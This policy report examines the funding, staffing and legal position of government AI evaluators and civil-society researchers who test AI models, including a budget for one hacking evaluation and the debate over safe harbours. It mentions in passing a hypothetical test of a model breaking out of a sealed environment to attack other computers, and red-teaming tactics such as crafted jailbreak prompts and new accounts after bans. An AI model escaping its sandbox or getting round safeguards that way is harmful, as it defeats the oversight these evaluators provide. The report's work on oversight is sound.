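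CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies on other evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also brings in guest researchers. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The think tank wants CAISI to grow, but it publishes its cost model, so others can check the estimates.

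CAISI has also had trouble keeping institutional knowledge. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has been filling in. A House committee has approved a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself stop directors from leaving.

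AI companies can spend far more than public bodies on evaluation and staff. Anthropic expects to put at least $1 billion over five years into having its models checked through embedded evaluation with Accenture. That is at least $200 million a year on average, more than twice the British and American budgets combined. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The Institute for Progress assumes a US government specialist would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026).

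### From the first request to the courtroom

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe can break out of a sealed test environment and attack other computers. Its officials must first decide what to request. A demand for "all documents on security" could bring a million pages, while a narrow one could miss the relevant log. The best person to draft the request is an investigator working with someone who has run such tests inside an AI company and knows what records they leave.

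The team then needs a test. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure and to check that a test is neither so easy that every strong model passes nor so hard that all fail. Test questions should stay private where possible. The guide covers automatically graded tests of models but leaves tests of agents largely to other documents. For a breakout test, a security researcher would have to build a realistic network with planted weaknesses, and a statistician would work out how many attempts the team needs.

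Running the test well is a separate skill. A model may fail because it has the wrong tools or misunderstands the instructions, so a machine-learning engineer has to try different set-ups until the model performs as well as it can. Experience goes out of date quickly because a set-up that suited last year's model may hold back a newer one.

Evaluators must then read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed, according to the Institute for Progress. This work needs a security researcher more than an engineer, because only someone who knows the field can tell a real attack from a lucky accident.

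Finally, the Commission may have to defend its finding in court, where a company challenging a large fine will pay experts to look for mistakes. From the first day, the team should therefore record the exact version of the model, every setting, and every change between runs. Defending the finding requires a lawyer with experience of contested investigations, a case manager who keeps the file in order, and an engineer who can explain the test to judges. The British and American institutes impose no fines, so they can usually do without the lawyers, but they need the other skills just as much.

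### A budget for one evaluation

The example below is a US public body that tests one new model's hacking ability for 20 business days, the EU Code's minimum for most evaluations. The staff figures come from the Institute for Progress, which puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year.

| Item | Published basis | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $350,000 per employee per year | 220 working days a year; 260 staff days | $414,000 |
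| Other overhead | 10% of staff costs | Same share for a single evaluation | $41,000 |
| Outside specialists | 10% of the two items above | Same share for a single evaluation | $46,000 |
| Running the model | 100 million tokens per run, as in the UK institute's larger hacking test | 500 runs at $2 per million tokens | $100,000 |
| AI help with reading | About $308 per transcript, from METR's credits in the Hugging Face case | 500 transcripts of similar length | $154,000 |
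| Security | None | Equipment, and an outside check of the test environment | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$795,000** |

The 260 staff days are also an assumption, made up of 10 days for deciding what to request, 60 for building and adapting tests, 100 for five people to run them, 40 for reading the results, 30 for writing the report and answering the company, and 20 for a security specialist. The 500 runs would cover 50 tasks, each attempted five times with the model's safeguards and five times without.

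The total falls between Brundage and colleagues' estimates for audits that give limited and moderate assurance. It does not include a court case.

Computing is the least certain item. The Institute for Progress sets aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for it, which would be about $36,000 here instead of $254,000. But that ratio is for a whole centre, including people who write standards and need little computing power. Using 10 million tokens per run would cut the cost of running the model to $10,000, but the test could miss abilities that appear only with more tokens. Even 100 million tokens per run may be too few, as in the British test, and a billion would cost $1 million for the runs alone.

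CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 12 evaluations a year at $795,000 each, if CAISI spent it on nothing else. AI companies release new models often enough to use up most of those evaluations.

### Pay and hiring rules

Raising pay is the most direct way to fix a staff shortage, and it costs little compared with what is at stake. Paying 40 specialists $100,000 more each would cost $4 million a year. No government will match OpenAI's stock awards, but it may not have to, because some senior people evidently will take public jobs. Between them, the British institute's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Better pay would mean such people give up less. The main risk is that other officials, who may do equally difficult work for less, will resent the higher pay.

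Some obstacles to hiring have little to do with salary. The AI Office's new posts are open only to EU citizens, which rules out most British and American engineers. Applicants must pass a general EU selection test before the Commission can hire them. They get a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to six years at most. The citizenship rule has a security purpose, since these officials may handle model weights, but the Commission could vet individuals instead. Longer contracts would cost almost nothing and keep institutional knowledge in the office.

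The posts are not expensive. The Omnibus financial statement budgets €2.642 million for 48 extra staff for six months, or about €110,000 per person per year. Doubling that for 40 people would add €4.4 million a year. In the United States, part of the problem is keeping staff. NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through departure schemes and cuts to probationary staff.

### Officials who come from industry and go back

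A secondment, in which an employer lends a member of staff for a year or two, brings in current knowledge that a government could not easily teach its own staff. It can also be cheap if the employer keeps paying the salary. But an engineer on loan from an AI company then still depends on that company for pay and a job, and might see a rival's secrets while at the regulator. The regulator could keep the engineer away from cases about their employer and its competitors, but there are so few leading companies that hardly any cases would remain. Such engineers are better suited to building general test software.

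Existing schemes mostly avoid this conflict by borrowing staff from other public bodies. The cost estimate for the Omnibus includes five experts on loan from national governments. The Institute for Progress suggests similar loans between US agencies, but regards them as a stopgap. Borrowed staff have fewer conflicts of interest, but they usually know less about how AI companies work.

Permanent moves from industry are more common and raise a milder version of the same question. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was briefly CAISI's director in April. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall, who replaced him, had run the Energy Department's science office. A body that refused to hire anyone who had worked at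 an AI company would lose many of the people best able to question those companies. It makes more sense to have officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a recent employer.

Moves from public bodies to AI companies may be harder to manage. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to antagonise it, and one who leaves to join it takes knowledge of the tests with them. A waiting period before such a job reduces both risks but also makes the public post less attractive. The AI Office's six-year limit increases the risks because it forces specialists to look for another employer, and AI companies are among the most likely. The new posts come with conflict-of-interest rules, but permanent contracts would reduce the pressure that makes those rules necessary.

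### Contractors and fees

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit the work of a role it lacks (Krywko). The AI Office's call lists ten kinds of technology specialist, from model-weight security to chip supply chains, so an office of this size will have only a few people in each. For rare skills, such as designing a test on dangerous viruses, hiring a contractor for three weeks is cheaper than employing someone all year.

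Contractors also take what they learn with them when they leave, and many of the qualified ones already work for AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists recommends government-funded research centres, which avoid that overlap because their agreements restrict outside work. Officials still need to know enough to recognise a poor report. A body that contracts out all its testing will eventually lose that knowledge and have to trust whoever it hires.

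Fees could pay for much of this. Five companies with revenues of $5 billion each could fund the $84 million budget proposed for CAISI with about 0.34% of their revenue. The EU's Omnibus proposal included testing fees when a developer asks the Commission to assess a high-risk AI system before sale, but not when the AI Office evaluates a general-purpose model.

The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Under the same formula, an AI company that makes a loss would pay nothing, so a fee based on revenue or computing power would work better. The law should fix the amount in advance, whatever officials find, so that a company cannot use payment as leverage. The Institute for Progress supports a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund some of NIST's work, including CAISI's. Voluntary gifts like these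 are riskier than a fee because a company that disliked an evaluation could stop giving.

### Shared tests and AI assistants

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. If one member built a test and shared it, each of the others could save most of the 60 days of building work in the budget above, which cost about $95,000 in staff time. The British institute already gives away its testing software, Inspect.

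Sharing results would save more, but it is harder, because a company may have agreed to show its model to only one government. Any mistake in a shared test also affects every member that uses it. If one question set leaks, a company could train its model to pass in ten jurisdictions at once. Members could reduce that risk by sharing the method and the software while each keeps some questions to itself.

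AI tools save the most time in reading. Assuming a specialist needs half a day to read each of the 500 transcripts in the budget, the job would take 250 days and cost about $398,000. If an AI model did the first reading and people spent 40 days on checks, the job would cost about $217,000. The saving disappears if the model misses important material.

The Network's guide recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgement on a representative sample, and checking the grading model for bias. It also warns that automation can draw evaluators towards things that are easy for a machine to score. It is seldom easy for a machine to score whether a model deceived its user. An official could have specialists judge 50 transcripts without seeing the tool's verdicts, then compare their judgements with the tool's. If the tool missed several serious cases, the team would have to read far more transcripts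 by hand.

The AI models best able to read transcripts belong to the companies under examination. An official who sends one company's transcripts to another company's model exposes secrets to a rival, and one who uses the same company's model has to rely on that company's own product to examine it. A public body with its own computers could instead run a model that anyone can download, although it would be weaker. This is feasible for the British institute, which has access to public computing. CAISI would have to pay for the chips out of its $10 million or borrow them from another agency.

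## Civil society: legal exposure, funding and expertise

CAISI can ask another agency to lend it chips, but a campaign group or small research non-profit that wants to test a model usually has a few ordinary user accounts, a grant that will run out in a year or two, and no power to demand anything from the company. Such groups still find problems that regulators and paid evaluators miss, largely because they look for different ones.

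### What these groups contribute

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online harm, published a test of ChatGPT in which its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through the programming interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. A month later two child safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours of conversation between characters on the companion service Character.AI and adults using accounts registered to children.

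A company would probably not have commissioned either study, and under the strictest contract terms that OpenAI has published, it could have blocked the release of the results. The testers also knew what parents worry about and roughly what a troubled teenager might type, which a specialist in AI deception may not. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. The evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced so far mostly study cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and none of them represents children, patients or workers.

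The groups accept shallow access in exchange for this freedom. CCDH's 53% figure applies only to responses to prompts that its staff chose because they were risky. Measuring how often real teenagers get such advice would require the company's logs, which CCDH could not see.

Most civil society researchers have no inside access to AI companies. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that, in their experience, outside safety research clustered on OpenAI's models, which anyone could query, and Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and test without risking an account. Researchers can also study what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment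 of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies supplied reports about themselves, and the researchers had to compile the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI.

None of these methods works on a model that only governments or selected customers can use. If AI companies build harmful capabilities into such models, "we wouldn't know", says Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

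### Testing without a contract

An evaluator with a contract has the company's permission to attack its model, but other researchers must work under the terms of service that every customer accepts. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024 and found that the terms generally banned bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce abusive material, both of which safety testers often have to do.

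The usual penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during work in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge whether those bans were unfair. In one public case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

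A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Longpre et al. say some people therefore choose safer subjects, such as a model's text instead of its more disturbing images. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, which leaves out anyone too worried to start such research.

Lawsuits are rarer but can cost far more. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over its research into hate speech on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had broken its terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer misuse. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. CCDH had to pay lawyers in the meantime. No AI company is known to have sued a safety researcher in this way,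 though OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking its products to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

| What a researcher risks in the United States | Existing protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| **The company closes the account** | The company's appeals process, if it has one | The company usually has no duty to reopen it |
| **The company sues for breach of its terms** | A promise not to sue, if the company has made one | The company may reserve the right to decide who acted in good faith |
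| **The company sues under the CFAA** | In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that misusing access one is allowed to have does not break the law | Returning under a new account after a ban may count as unauthorised access |
| **Prosecutors bring charges under the CFAA** | A 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security research | The policy may not cover research on bias or other non-security problems, and officials can change it |
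| **The company sues for breaking a digital lock** | The Copyright Office's 2024 view that common testing methods do not break the law | Some other methods, such as breaking encryption for non-security research |

The last row concerns Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it rejected one for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office reasoned that companies' control of their platforms, not Section 1201, caused researchers' difficulties, so Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on such exemptions, had supported an exemption.

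Although the Copyright Office refused the exemption, it helped researchers by saying that tricking a model with crafted prompts, evading limits on the number of queries, and opening a new account after a ban do not in themselves violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes this in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* but points out that it is not an exemption. The office's view also doesn't bind a court applying a different law, so a researcher who opens a new account after a ban could still face a CFAA claim.

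### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from account bans and legal action. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise both protections.

In the legal half, the company promises not to sue anyone who follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It waives the terms of service that would forbid the research, treats the work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and makes no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

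The technical half protects researchers' accounts. The company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and does not limit a study because the result might embarrass it. It has independent reviewers assess applications for research access, lets researchers appeal suspensions and restores accounts it should not have closed.

In return, researchers must report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or look for other people's data. If they come across such data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

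Researchers need companies to promise both not to sue them and not to close their accounts, because neither promise covers the other risk. Even with both promises, researchers could still face criminal prosecution, which companies cannot rule out. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments address this risk through legislation or official policy.

The company's main worry is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, legal protection depends on what people do, whatever they call themselves. Someone who jailbreaks a model and uses the result to attack a hospital has broken the conditions, so the company can still sue. A court can judge that conduct afterwards, but a company's automated filter has to decide within seconds whether to answer. If the company waits for proof of bad faith before refusing, a malicious user may already have the instructions.

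Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to handle researchers' accounts. Universities and other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by them. Alternatively, the company could keep the decision but publish its criteria and hear appeals. Advance approval seems better for research on weapons or hacking, where a mistake could be irreversible. An appeal after a wrongful ban would usually be enough for a study of how a chatbot talks to teenagers.

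Legal protection for good-faith research does little if the company alone decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, though the researchers found the wording ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Stanford HAI wrote in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Many of these developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

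In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws, published a standard promise that its clients can adopt. HackerOne (2026) says the promise clearly authorises researchers to test AI systems in good faith. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against them and to support them if others sue, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The promise also covers safety research and unexpected behaviour, which many older ones leave out. But it is voluntary, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programmes.

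Rules for security research do not always suit other work. Anthropic's policy on reporting flaws, for example, expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. One successful break-in is enough to prove a software flaw, but a group measuring how often a chatbot encourages an eating disorder has to test it hundreds of times, which exceeds that minimum.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the 2024 proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and not to retaliate by legal or technical means for testing or for publishing the findings. Evaluators must meet conditions much like those of Longpre and colleagues, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than contracts that let a company veto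 a report. However, the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. The promise also covers only research on systemic risks, so a small group studying bias in job advice might not qualify. Meta has not signed the Code.

Legislators have mostly dealt with traditional security research. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the reporting of security flaws, describes a Latvian draft law that would let people probe the systems of essential services but access only the data needed to find a flaw. In September, *Policy Pulse* listed a reform of Britain's Computer Misuse Act as still under consideration. In the United States, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, urged lawmakers to encourage AI safety research as Congress already encourages security research. The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201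 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026), but any new exemptions would not take effect until October 2027.

### Access by right: the EU's Digital Services Act

A safe harbour lets researchers keep using the access they already have. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, goes further and requires companies to hand over data. This requirement applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

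Article 40 of the DSA creates two kinds of access:

- **Public data.** Researchers, including those at non-profits, can get data that is already visible on the platform, such as posts and view counts. They apply to the platform itself.
- **Internal data.** Researchers at universities and other research organisations can ask for data that the public cannot see. A national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, checks the application and orders the platform to supply the data.

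Both kinds of access are for research into systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children's health. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data secure. Those who get internal data must publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change an order that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way to meet the researchers' need, and the regulator decides.

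Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. Researchers could not request internal data until that month, more than three years after the EU adopted the law, because the Commission first had to write the detailed rules.

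Some researchers have gone to court to get data. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, won a temporary order in February 2025 for X's public data on the German election. X argued that a German court could not hear the case. Suing lets a group act without waiting for the Commission, but data about an election may still arrive after the vote.

The law applies to AI products only where they are part of a designated service. X's chatbot Grok is built into the platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok after it produced sexualised images of real people. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. This was far above the threshold for designation and led the Commission to consider whether the DSA's strictest rules should apply.

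Designation under the DSA would help a group like CCDH a good deal. Through a university partner, it could ask for anonymised figures on how the service responds to young users who mention self-harm. It would not get the weights, a version without safeguards or an unreleased OpenAI model, because the DSA deals with risks from a service that people use. The AI Act covers models but gives outside researchers no comparable right to data.

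### Money, staff and political influence

A single donor, Coefficient Giving, supplies much of the money for work on catastrophic risks from AI. Then called Open Philanthropy, it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to an overview by the researcher Stephen McAleese. Its median grant in the field was about $257,000, less than a third of the cost of the $795,000 evaluation budgeted in the previous section. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding a subject, many groups would have to drop it at about the same time.

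Groups that work on discrimination, labour or children's safety depend more on traditional foundations. In October 2025, ten of these, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. OpenAI's foundation had also granted $40.5 million to 208 non-profits by December 2025. These recipients would find it awkward to campaign against their donor.

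Civil society groups have few staff. Encode AI, the policy group whose general counsel criticised the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, had three full-time employees in 2025 when it helped to pass California's SB 53. That work required lawyers and organisers more than engineers. A group of that size could not have checked a company's technical claim that a proposed test was impossible.

AI companies can also spend much more on politics than civil society groups can. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $26 million. US tax law widens the gap, because a charity that uses the standard spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. Many charities set up a separate lobbying arm, but donors get no tax deduction for supporting it.

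In elections, AI industry money supports both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival group that supports stronger safeguards, hoped to raise $50 million for the 2026 elections and received $20 million from Anthropic. One of its founders, the former congressman Brad Carson, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic's support made it easier for opponents to accuse safety campaigners of serving the company's interests.

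Drafting rules takes staff time as well as money. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in writing the EU's Code of Practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and a few of them, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, came from non-profits. But the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that AI companies had private workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most other participants could do little in meetings except submit questions online and vote for one another's. Some separate meetings made sense, because the companies had to supply technical details that nobody else knew. Civil society groups could still comment on each draft in writing, but they had only a few weeks to do so, while the companies had whole departments for this work.

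### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, NBC News reported that October. It issued the subpoenas in its court case with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop OpenAI from converting into a conventional company. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said a sheriff's deputy delivered his at home one evening in August, while the group was working on SB 53. It covered his private messages about the bill and any contacts with Musk.

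Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Kwon said subpoenas were to be expected in litigation. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

The explanation accounts for some of OpenAI's demands better than others. A company may reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is paying groups that file briefs against it, and at least one recipient, the Future of Life Institute, had previously taken money from Musk. The demand for messages about a California bill had little to do with that question. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, had not joined the case, but its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI asked for a list of all the journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had spoken to about the company's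 restructuring.

Whatever OpenAI intended, the demands burdened these small organisations. Johnston said insurers cited the subpoena when they declined to cover the Midas Project. Former employees who had spoken to a group in confidence also had reason to fear that OpenAI would learn their names.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

Lawyers can sometimes obtain information that no test of a model would reveal. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. It covers an agency's correspondence with a company, unless an exemption applies, but it does not apply to companies themselves.

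On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against abuses of government power, asked four agencies for the text of the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. It also asked about the framework's participants, terms and legal authority, and about GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret review and Congress was about to decide on a law that GOLD EAGLE depended on.

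It sued on September 1 with the help of an outside law firm and filed six supporting declarations the same day, including one from a California state senator (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Its proposed order would have given the agencies until September 30 to produce the records and explain any refusals (Protect Democracy, 2026).

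The government responded quickly, releasing 132 pages by mid-September, but they were almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. Despite that agreement, the government refused on October 30 to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

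The refusal came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the legal ground for keeping it secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out what the index contains:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it on grounds that include national security.
- On the question of legal authority, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, and withheld it as confidential advice.
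- The other 28 records tell AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before release. The government says it derived these partners from the companies' confidential customer lists.

Three months' work produced the modest result of showing outsiders how short the framework was and where the names of the trusted partners came from. The index also suggests that the companies' existing customers had a better chance of early access than others. This would concern their competitors, but the public cannot check it without the names. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. A judge can read withheld records in private and order the release of parts that no exemption covers, such as a paragraph on who may apply.

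Protect Democracy needed no engineers, computing power or permission from an AI company for any of this. Others are using the same tool. The Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announces a suit on behalf of a news organisation for records of how senior military officials use AI. But the tool can obtain only records the government holds, so it can't reach tests a company runs on its own models without official involvement. If the framework is ever released, someone with technical knowledge will have to judge whether its tests make sense.

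### Comparing the remedies

**Shared technical teams.** Civil society groups could share technical staff, since many need a machine-learning engineer for a month but few need one all year. At $350,000 per technical employee, the figure used earlier for US public bodies, a team of ten would cost $3.5 million a year, or $100,000 each for 35 groups. As a precedent, Amnesty International's Security Lab examined phones for spyware on behalf of 17 news organisations in 2021, and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab checked its methods. A shared team could also keep a common record of flaws in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting such flaws, describes existing catalogues as fragmented. The groups would have to agree on whose project comes first, and a mistake by the team would damage all of them.

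**Public computing power.** The US, Britain and the EU all have programmes that give researchers time on publicly funded machines. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan another, called CalCompute, but the state still has to fund it. Researchers can use such machines to run models that anyone can download, but the machines don't give them access to closed models. Computing power alone would therefore draw researchers further towards the models that are already easiest to study.

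Civil society groups could keep unpopular projects going if their money came from several funders that did not control the results. A tenth of Humanity AI's planned spending would be $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's entire budget. A levy on AI companies could also help if an independent board made the grants. Governments might still withhold money from groups that sue them, as Protect Democracy did, so public money should not be the only source.

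**Legal defence.** A statutory safe harbour would prevent many disputes, and a defence fund would help with the rest. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, set up in 2023, helps to pay lawyers for people who report security flaws in good faith. A similar fund for AI research could cover work on bias and child safety, and could advise groups that receive a subpoena. It would cost little in years with few cases and might discourage weak claims, but one long case could exhaust it.

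Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office supervises the general-purpose models themselves, but the Act expressly gives only companies that build on a model the right to complain about its developer. A civil society group can write to the Office but may get no answer. Britain's consumer law has a useful alternative, the super-complaint. When a body designated by the government, such as the consumer association Which?, presents evidence that a market is harming consumers, the competition regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days.

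A super-complaint on AI would be cheap and would not reveal any company's secrets, because the regulator would investigate. It would also make better use of civil society's knowledge. CCDH could have submitted its conversations with ChatGPT, and a regulator with access to the logs could have checked how many real teenagers had received similar advice. But groups without technical help would struggle to gather convincing evidence, so the right to complain would work best alongside a shared technical team. A safe harbour should come first, since the evidence often depends on tests that the companies' terms forbid.

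### Accountability and expertise

Sceptics ask why these groups should have special rights when nobody elected them and they answer mainly to their donors. In 2023, Politico reported that a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy had placed AI staff in congressional offices, and critics saw this as a billionaire's network steering policy towards speculative dangers. Alarming results also make it easier for campaigners to raise money. A group that chooses risky prompts and publishes the worst answers may mislead parents about what an ordinary conversation is like, and a group that misunderstands a model may demand a rule that doesn't improve safety.

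Civil society groups that want protected access may have hidden interests, and the remedy is much the same as for paid evaluators. These groups should publish their funding, their prompts and how they scored the answers. The DSA already requires researchers to disclose their funding, and it gives them data but no power over the platform. Publishing the prompts also lets the company or a rival researcher repeat the test.

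The expertise needed depends on the question. An engineer may know why a model gave a dangerous answer, but someone who runs a helpline for people with eating disorders is better placed to recognise that the answer is dangerous. Testing an advanced model for subtle deception requires specialists, and most civil society groups should leave it to others or hire help. The objection that these groups are unelected would carry more weight if they were asking to make decisions. If they have a right to be heard, the regulator still has to check their evidence. A group that gets its facts wrong can waste officials' time, but it cannot take a model off the market.
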